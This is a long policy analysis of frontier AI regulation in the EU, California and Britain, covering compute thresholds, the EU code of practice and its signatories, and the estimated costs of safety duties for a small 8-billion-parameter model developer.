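The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that competently performs a wide range of tasks and fits into many different products, but the definition contains no number. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which apply it to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. It is the typical compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the 6 × P × D formula. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the models it had found below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

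The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for some of the documents listed below.

| Duty under the AI Act | General-purpose model | The same, if open source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
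| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

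The duties for an ordinary general-purpose model mostly concern information and copyright. A company with a model at 10^24 FLOP must record how it tested the model and what it found, but it can comply with these duties without running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It can include narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, but it does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires companies with many users to get extra permission. The developer also loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through its own website and must pay or see advertisements there.

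The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and that publishing a model already makes it transparent. The second reason is weaker for safety, because published parameters reveal little about what a model can do until somebody tests it. The exemption gives an open-weight developer just below 10^25 FLOP fewer documentation duties than a closed competitor, even though strangers can modify its model and it cannot withdraw the model after release.

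### Rebuttal and designation

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk must prove its case when it notifies the European Commission. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and advises developers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal. A model that could help someone build a weapon is still treated as a systemic risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse, and the refusals count only as one way of reducing that risk.

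The frontier duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument. They stop if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Heim and Koessler would start with inexpensive duties, whereas a European developer must meet all the frontier duties until the Commission clears its model.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment but must give new reasons.

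Designation is the closest thing in the Act to a capability threshold, and it suits the strong, efficient models that a FLOP count misses. One weakness is that the Act compares a model's abilities with those of "the most advanced models", which the Commission does not take to mean a fixed level. A small company's model in 2028 might find the same software flaws as the best model of 2026 but be far behind the best models of 2028. The Commission could then designate it only if its impact was as great as theirs.

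The other weakness is that the Commission has to find out about the model on its own, since a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it. More inference compute makes this harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that an ability which normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each problem. A company could build such a system without anything in its training records that would alert the Commission.

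### Modifying another company's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. SB 53 does not make clear what duties such a company has. In the earlier example, a company used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^26. A third of the original compute is about 6.7 × 10^25, more than thirty times what the company used, so in Europe it would have no duties as a model provider.

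If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The substitute can be much stricter. A company that added 5 × 10^24 to the same model would take on no duties if it knew the original figure, but would become a provider with the frontier duties if it did not. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create a legal problem for companies that adapt its models.

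A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute has to document only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Sparing these businesses paperwork is reasonable, but the amount of compute is a poor guide to how a modification affects safety. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, as Ansari notes, and it usually takes far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a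 smaller modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it has not explained how it would learn of such a modification.

### Changes in 2026

Neither threshold moved in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's July summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 10^23 as the current indicative figure, and the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, updated on 20 July, still give 10^25 for systemic risk. The summer's Digital Omnibus mainly helped smaller firms in other ways, such as by extending concessions for small and medium-sized businesses to somewhat larger ones.

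Article 51 of the Act (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the upper threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed reviewing the figure at regular intervals. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is unhelpful for small, efficient models, because raising the threshold would release more developers from the frontier duties, while clearer criteria would help the Commission decide which models below it to designate.

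### Who signed the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out ways of meeting the Act's duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew on more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led work on that chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models it covers.

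Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

The Commission does not publish the signatories' training compute, so the number below 10^25 is an estimate. Judging by the scale of their models, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI probably each have at least one above it. That leaves fifteen:

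- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb and IBM
- LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

The estimate could be wrong for two or three of these companies, most likely Cohere, Domyn and IBM. IBM and ServiceNow are large corporations and Fastweb is an Italian telecoms operator, so the number of small companies is closer to a dozen, even counting well-funded start-ups such as Cohere.

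In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories. By 1 August, the day before it gained the power to impose fines, its list had lost eight names and gained one. All eight were small organisations, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. If the estimate is right, more than a third of the signatories below 10^25 left the list within about four months. The Commission gave no reason. The eight may have withdrawn because fines were coming, or the Commission may have removed them because they did not provide a general-purpose model, in which case their signatures had committed them to nothing.

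### What a small signatory has agreed to

For a company whose model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are mostly a way to meet duties it already has under the AI Act, so signing them is not really voluntary compliance.

A company that has no systemic-risk model and does not plan to build one may choose to sign the safety chapter, but the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. For those models, the company would take on work designed for the largest developers. It would need a safety framework and strong cybersecurity, and it would have to decide who in the company is responsible for risk.

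That last task could demand a lot of a small company. The chapter's eighth commitment separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. A bank can divide the roles between departments, but in a firm of ten people the same two or three might hold all of them and would then be checking their own decisions. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should interpret the division and added a detailed checklist.

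The public list does not show whether any company whose models are below 10^25 FLOP has named a model for this treatment. Of the current signatories, only xAI has a note saying which chapters it signed. A customer who sees a start-up listed with Google and OpenAI could easily assume that all three follow the same safety rules, but the start-up may have no safety commitment that applies to any model it sells.

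Even if a company names a model, the Commission has little to enforce. The Commission states that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those already in the Act. In its invitation to sign, it described a signature as a way for providers to "signal their intent" to follow the code. A company that skips an evaluation it promised under the safety chapter does not breach the Act unless the Commission has designated the model.

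### What signing brings

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A start-up without a legal department could reasonably sign just to have a ready-made form to fill in.

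Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. A small company can use it to hear early how officials interpret the rules. The Commission also openly offers signatories a reputational benefit. In April 2026 its page promised them less administration and more legal certainty than other methods of compliance, and the August version promised "more legal certainty and trust".

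Researchers do not appear to have asked the small signatories why they signed, so how much each of these benefits mattered to them is unknown. The benefits favour a modest commitment. Signing the transparency and copyright chapters makes compliance easier, and any signature puts a company on the public list. Naming a weak model under the safety chapter would add cost without making compliance much easier, because the Act requires no safety evaluation of that model. A company might still do it to win a cautious customer, but it would have to tell the customer itself, since the list would not show it.

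### Looking for changes in behaviour

There is no public evidence that any signatory below 10^25 changed its testing or its documentation because it signed.

This does not prove that nothing changed, because much of the evidence would not be public. Companies give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and they give information about a model to the companies that build on it. Training-data summaries are public, but the law requires them whether or not a company signed the code. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and the duties for new models began on 2 August, so if a company's documents improved that autumn, the law is at least as likely an explanation as the code.

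Older models would give a cleaner comparison. A developer that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If signatories documented their old models well before the deadline and similar companies outside the code waited, that would suggest that signing mattered. For the safety chapter, a company could publish the evaluations it ran before and after signing, along with any release it delayed or safeguard it added as a result. The AI Office could ask signatories for both kinds of evidence without new legislation.

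The code's promises address some likely harms better than others. Information for the companies that build on a model can prevent accidents, for example by warning a clinic's software supplier that the model is unreliable in German. A ready-made form may help a small developer write that warning down. The safety chapter is narrower, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It therefore suits a strong model below the 10^25 threshold much better than a weak one, and naming such a model would be one of the more valuable things a small signatory could do.

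### Checks and penalties

The Commission can now check a small company's compulsory documents and fine it for leaving them out, but it is less clear how often it will. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. They cover the whole European market, including the largest American laboratories, so a start-up with a model at 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to be a high priority.

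The first known case fits that expectation. By mid-October 2026 the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's hacking incidents, the first enforcement test of the rules according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, says the AI Office had first read documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month.

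Both companies have signed the code, so signing does not prevent regulatory scrutiny. When the voluntary documents fell short, officials could demand more under threat of a fine, which shows why it matters that a legal duty backs a promise. Even so, legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and at least one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

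For a small signatory, the consequences of breaking a commitment depend on which chapter of the code it comes from. A company that fails to write the required documentation risks a fine, even if it has signed the code. It can drop an optional safety commitment for a model below 10^25 FLOP without a fine under the Act, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission's page lists only current signatories, so a customer would have to compare old and new copies of the page to notice that a company had left.

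## An 8-billion-parameter model taken through the frontier duties

Suppose a company of ten people trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. That is about seven times the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, but only about 1/14 of its higher threshold of 10^25 and 1/139 of California's threshold of 10^26. The company decides to take on every frontier duty anyway.

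*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two open-weight models built mainly by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The smaller one matches the hypothetical model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so its test results give some idea of what an evaluation can find at this size.

Much depends on how the company distributes its model. In one version of the example, the company hosts the model, and customers send requests to its servers without ever receiving the parameters, or weights. In the other, it publishes the weights under a free licence.

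### What the law already requires

In the EU, the hosting company must meet the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model, chiefly documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Under the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, so the results of any voluntary test belong in a file that the AI Office can request. The open-source exemption frees the open-weight company from the documentation duty, but the company must still have a copyright policy, summarize the training data and cooperate with officials.

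SB 53 requires nothing from either version of the company, but another California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), applies to models of any size. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money, must post a description of its training data, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, and a reader would learn little from the description about whether the model is dangerous.

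### A budget for ten people

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what a developer would spend to comply with an early and unusually strict draft of the European rules. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the example model used, it puts the cost at €362,500 for internal evaluation, €101,162 for external evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, or about €824,000 in total.

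The Future Society calls such costs negligible because they come to 1.34% of the investment in the model. But that investment includes €41 million for a year of salaries, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and a company of ten has a much smaller payroll. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for its training run costs about $500,000, less than the full compliance programme.

The internal evaluation figure is based on five people working for three months at San Francisco salaries, which, according to the analysis, are two to three times European ones. In Europe the same work might cost €120,000 to €180,000. The estimates for the smaller tasks below are based on an employee costing €100,000 a year, or about €2,000 a week. They are rough, but good enough to distinguish duties that take two weeks from those that need a whole department.

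### Dangerous-capability evaluation

The Apertus team tested its models by hand for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, along with several less extreme risks. It found room for improvement but nothing that would have justified delaying the release. These were spot checks, so they rule out little beyond obvious problems.

Meta tested a larger model more thoroughly. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the model in the example. A clean result was less predictable here, because a model that writes good software might also be good at attacking it. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 10 of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions and 1 of 12 harder exercises in exploiting software flaws.

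The 8-billion-parameter model did not take over any of ten practice machines, although Meta told it what kinds of flaw each machine had and supplied the answer whenever it failed a step. Three larger open-weight models also failed on all ten. Meta found that the model performed similarly to or worse than those three in chemistry and biology, and concluded that releasing it would add little to the existing risk.

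Meta tested the model with only two basic tools and did not retrain it to remove its refusals, as a determined attacker could do with downloaded weights. Omitting this retraining matters more for large models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards releases more dangerous ability in larger models.

Meta judges a model by whether it is more dangerous than the best free alternatives, a test that a model with 8 billion parameters will nearly always pass. This is a sensible way to judge what one release adds. The problem is that if every developer compares its model with the last release, the general level of ability can rise a long way without any model failing.

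Tests of ordinary misuse are more revealing at this size. HarmBench, a standard benchmark, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), the smaller Apertus model complied 39% of the time. Of the other 8-billion-parameter models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list, Llama 3.1 complied 42% of the time, Qwen3 17% and Marin 5%. A company can improve a bad score by improving its training, and a customer can use the scores to choose between models.

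Better refusals reduce misuse directly for the hosting company but do less for the open-weight company, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. For that reason, the Apertus team left jailbreak resistance to filters added by whoever runs its models. It concentrated on removing toxic text and personal information from the training data, since a model cannot easily reproduce text it was not trained on.

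Two people could run public benchmarks and a short set of hacking and biology tests in four weeks, for about €16,000. Outsiders can repeat the tests on open weights without asking the company for permission. They can also test a hosted model if the company's terms allow it, but they cannot remove its safeguards first.

### Safety framework

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds and commit the company to stronger security and tighter controls on use when a model gets close to one. Most of the twelve companies also say when they would halt a release.

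The company in the example could copy one of these documents in an afternoon. Its model would be too weak to come near any of the thresholds, and that weakness would satisfy this duty more completely than any of the other six.

A framework for this company is worth writing only if it covers things that could happen, such as the release of its next model. The company could commit to a full evaluation before it releases any model that was trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP or that solves twice as many hacking tasks as the current one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that companies without thresholds set in advance tend to make such decisions ad hoc. A start-up whose investors are waiting for a launch would be especially prone to that.

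The other is harm from the current model. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and a small model can contribute to all of these. Writing a similar framework might take two people two weeks, at a cost of €8,000. Outsiders could read it but would have trouble telling whether the company followed it. The open-weight company also has to make its most important decisions before release, because it cannot recall the model afterwards.

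### Weight security

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the theft of model weights, so a company that follows the standard pattern will probably promise to prevent it. Theft would mostly hurt the hosting company's business. The public would be hardly any worse off, because the stolen model would be about as good as several that anyone can download for free.

Basic precautions are sensible, such as limiting who can reach the weights and logging access. They might take one engineer five weeks, or €10,000. A company of ten could not defend the weights against a foreign intelligence service, which would have no need for them anyway. The company would do better to spend any extra money on protecting its customers' conversations, which may contain medical or financial details. An outsider would need access to the company's systems to check any of these protections.

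Once the open-weight company has published its model, theft is no longer a concern. Tampering is still possible, since someone could circulate an altered copy under the company's name. The company can publish a checksum at almost no cost, which is a short code that lets anyone who downloads the model confirm they have the original file.

### Monitoring of use

Monitoring changes the hosting company's daily work more than any other duty. If one account generates thousands of messages pretending to come from a bank, the company can notice and suspend it. The company would need software to flag suspicious accounts and someone working about half-time to review them, at €50,000 a year.

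Monitoring makes misuse harder but does not prevent it, because a suspended fraudster can switch to an open-weight model. The company also has to read some of its customers' conversations, and it should tell customers that it does. Outsiders would have to rely on published figures, such as how many accounts were suspended and why, unless an auditor looked at the logs.

The open-weight company cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own computers, and it cannot suspend a user. It can watch public sites for modified versions and ask the sites to remove the worst ones. If other firms host the model, they can monitor how it is used, and the open-weight company can tell them what kinds of misuse to expect.

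### Incident reporting

If the company adopts SB 53's definition of an incident, it will probably never have anything to report. A weak model is unlikely to contribute to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so the company can keep its promise without doing anything. The EU code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, with shorter ones for graver harms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Adopting those deadlines would make little difference if the company had no incidents to report.

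A lower bar for harm would give the company something to report. It could record every case in which its model contributed to an injury, a crime or a significant financial loss, and publish a list each year. Setting this up might take one person two weeks, at a cost of €4,000, and maintaining it might take a few hours a month.

Incident reporting also works for open-weight models. The Apertus team launched a public repository with its models where anyone can report a bad output. Outsiders can read the reports and see whether anyone addresses them, which is more than they can learn from most safety frameworks. The developers cannot fix copies already downloaded, but they can warn users and correct the next version.

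### Whistleblower protection

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only people who work for frontier developers. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general rule against retaliation, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. An engineer at the example company who discovers that a manager deleted an alarming test result may have no breach to report if no law required the test.

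The company could close this gap in its employment contracts by promising not to punish staff for raising safety concerns with the authorities and stating that confidentiality clauses do not apply to such reports. An internal channel would offer little anonymity among ten people, so an outside lawyer should receive the complaints. The arrangement might cost €5,000 a year. Staff could enforce the promise in court, and outsiders could read it if the company published it.

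Whistleblower protection is useful for a model of any size, hosted or open. It also makes the company's other promises more believable, because an employee who can speak safely is one of the people most likely to reveal a broken promise. It therefore comes closest of the seven duties to a costly signal.

### Outside audit

The Future Society estimates that an external evaluation costs about €101,000, which is around a fifth of what this company paid for computing. The EU code requires signatories to have independent experts test models with systemic risk, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this rule as an answer to longstanding concerns. But the code exempts some models, including those at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably qualify, so the company would be paying for an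 audit that the code would not require even if it applied.

A smaller audit could be better value. The auditor could check what outsiders cannot: whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether anyone reviews flagged accounts, and what happened to users' complaints. The audit could leave out the search for weapons expertise, which the model almost certainly lacks.

The open-weight company can invite scrutiny of the model itself more cheaply by publishing how it was built. The Apertus team published its training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so researchers can examine steps that most companies keep private. But nobody is obliged to examine them, and a small company's model may attract no attention.

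### Whether practice pays off

Even if a weak model's tests nearly all come back clean, they may still be worth running for the information and the practice.

The information gained from a clean result depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose that one model in a hundred at this size has an unexpected dangerous ability, and that a full evaluation would find it 80% of the time with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of such an ability from 1% to about 0.2%. For a strong, efficient model that started at 20%, the same result would lower the chance to about 5%.

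At €362,500 per evaluation, developers of weak models would spend about €45 million for each danger they found, compared with €2.3 million for developers of stronger models. With the €16,000 set of tests, developers of weak models would spend €3.2 million per danger found, even if the tests caught only half of the dangers. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, but they suggest running the cheaper tests on a weak model first, and a full evaluation only if something surprising turns up. A small model distilled from a much stronger one would warrant a higher initial estimate of the probability of danger, and probably more testing.

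Testing a model is useful practice only if the staff can learn from the results. If the model scores zero on everything, they mainly learn how to start the software. Meta's programming model took over no practice machines, but it completed 41% of the intermediate steps on average. With a score like that, a team can tell whether its next model has improved, and it gets used to interpreting partial successes.

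Some duties carry over to a stronger model more easily than others. The company can reuse its testing software, its system for flagging accounts and its contacts for incident reports. A whistleblower clause stays in force by default. An audit of the old model provides little evidence about the new one, and a framework helps only if it already covers what the company will do when the next model is stronger.

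Reflection, an AI developer, managed this kind of work with little public practice beforehand. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the company's first open-weight model. By the standard formula, Beam's main training run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times as much as the 8-billion-parameter example. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which could have taken the total past 10^25 FLOP. Reflection assessed Beam for risks involving biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and had outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular, test it before release.

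The readiness argument is stronger for a company of ten, provided it intends to train larger models, because it has to build up its evaluation skills gradually. A company that can afford 10,500 chips can hire experienced evaluators when it needs them.

The cheap versions of evaluation, framework, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would together cost about €33,000, and the hosting company would pay another €50,000 a year for monitoring. A small team could afford that, and most of the money would go toward addressing harms that its model could plausibly cause.

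| Duty | Harm it addresses at this size | Rough cost | Can outsiders check? | If hosted | If weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Help with hacking or weapons, probably absent; ordinary misuse | €16,000 for a screen, €362,500 in full | Partly if hosted, fully if open | Severe-risk tests nearly always clean; refusal tests useful | The same, but users can remove refusals |
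| Safety framework | Whatever the company chooses to cover | €8,000 | The text, but hardly the practice | Met automatically if copied from a large developer | The same, and no recall after release |
| Weight security | Theft and tampering | €10,000 | Not without access | Mainly protects the business | Pointless against theft; a checksum helps against tampering |
| Monitoring of use | Fraud and other repeated misuse | €50,000 a year | Only through published figures or an audit | Very useful | Mostly impossible |
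| Incident reporting | Harms that users notice | €4,000 to set up | Yes, if reports are public | Useful with a low bar, empty with SB 53's | The same |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden risks and broken promises | €5,000 a year | Yes, if the contract wording is public | Useful at any size | Useful at any size |
| Outside audit | False claims about the other duties | €101,000, less if narrow | Yes, if the auditor publishes its findings | Better spent on the company's practices than on the model | The same; outsiders can test the model for free |

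## British policy, the Seoul and White House commitments, and the small companies that signed

Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI, so Britain has no compute threshold. Neither OpenAI nor a ten-person company with an 8-billion-parameter model has any frontier duties there. Under British law, developers can choose whether to test their models for severe risks, publish a safety framework or let British officials examine a model before release.

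Companies also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Some of the companies that signed were well behind the frontier. Researchers have since compared the promises with what the companies published.

### The promised AI bill

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election campaign. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts this with the far broader scope of the EU AI Act. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share information from their testing.

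Once in office, the government said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the same companies. It also planned to put the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Neither plan had produced a bill by the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislation for the coming session. The speech covered cybersecurity, health data and facial recognition but included no standalone AI bill, according to Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

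Ministers have since given mixed signals. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said that no single country could pass a frontier AI law (Constantin, 2026).

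The promised bill would not have covered small developers, since it was meant for a "handful of companies". The measure most likely to affect them now is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment that would let officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation are to follow.

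Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, Britain could gain power over developers of any size without passing an AI bill. The secondary legislation will probably determine how much of the power officials can use, and on whom. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also mentions near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. A rule that covered near misses would avoid the problem California had with the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside the law partly because the damage was limited.

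### What the AI Security Institute tests

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. In October it was evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after ministers had spent weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government to keep its pre-release access to models. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, describes the institute's subject as "the most advanced AI systems" and gives no further rule for choosing them. Narayan had told Parliament in July that the institute already received early access to the main frontier models of developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

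In practice, the institute seems to test a model if it considers the model advanced enough and the developer agrees. One advantage over a compute threshold is that the institute can ask for a strong model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP as readily as one that took 5 × 10^26, without knowing either figure. Its tests can also reveal a lot about such models. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

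Small developers have no obvious way to get the institute's help with evaluating their models. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered AI companies its expertise "to support them with independent evaluation of their AI models". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sets no minimum company size, but it doesn't explain how to apply, and the only company leaders it names are those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

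Capacity would be a problem even if anyone could apply. The Future Society estimated that a full internal evaluation would take five people three months. At that rate, 100 specialists could evaluate 80 models a year if they did nothing else, but they also do research. It would make little sense for them to spend that time on models that are almost certainly harmless. The institute can still help small companies indirectly through its evaluation software, Inspect, which has been free since 2024 and lets them run many of the same kinds of test themselves. If a company publishes its model's weights, the institute can also test the model without asking.

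The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want firmer arrangements. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act if officials think a model is more dangerous than the company does.

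The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework. Most correspond to frontier duties that California or the EU already imposes on some developers, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In one unusual item, the committee calls for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which matters most for open-weight models. It also says Britain may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The committee's summary does not restrict that duty to the largest companies, so it could apply to a start-up whose chatbot helps fraudsters as well as to a laboratory whose model could attack a power grid.

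### The fear of losing access

Reynolds's main argument against a law is that American companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials also worry that creating a regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. If the companies can refuse to cooperate, a law that annoys them could leave the government knowing less than it does now.

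The threat to leave Britain is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. The EU backs its frontier AI rules with fines, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed its code of practice. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it than by leaving the EU. Still, it would be giving up paying customers to avoid tests it already undergoes voluntarily. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain, wherever they build it.

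The access argument also does not apply to British start-ups, because Parliament could require a developer in Leeds to report incidents without any risk that OpenAI would withdraw a model. Reynolds also objects that rules are pointless if a country has no one to regulate, but that is truer of frontier laboratories than of small developers, of which Britain has plenty. However, duties for small British developers alone would be hard to defend, because their models are the least likely to cause a catastrophe.

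Open-weight models do not fit the argument well either. No foreign company can withdraw a model that British users have already downloaded, but a British law would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no business in the country. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, wants independent researchers to have access to advanced models before release, including open-weight ones. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. The Budget had already provided another £500 million, but that covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing.

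For now, the government is pursuing an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency. One of the four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks.

On 4 December, King Charles published a new set of principles drawn up with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. Their organisers do not intend them as a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A small company could endorse them all without changing anything it does, because it would be hard to say what counts as a breach.

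### What companies promised in Seoul

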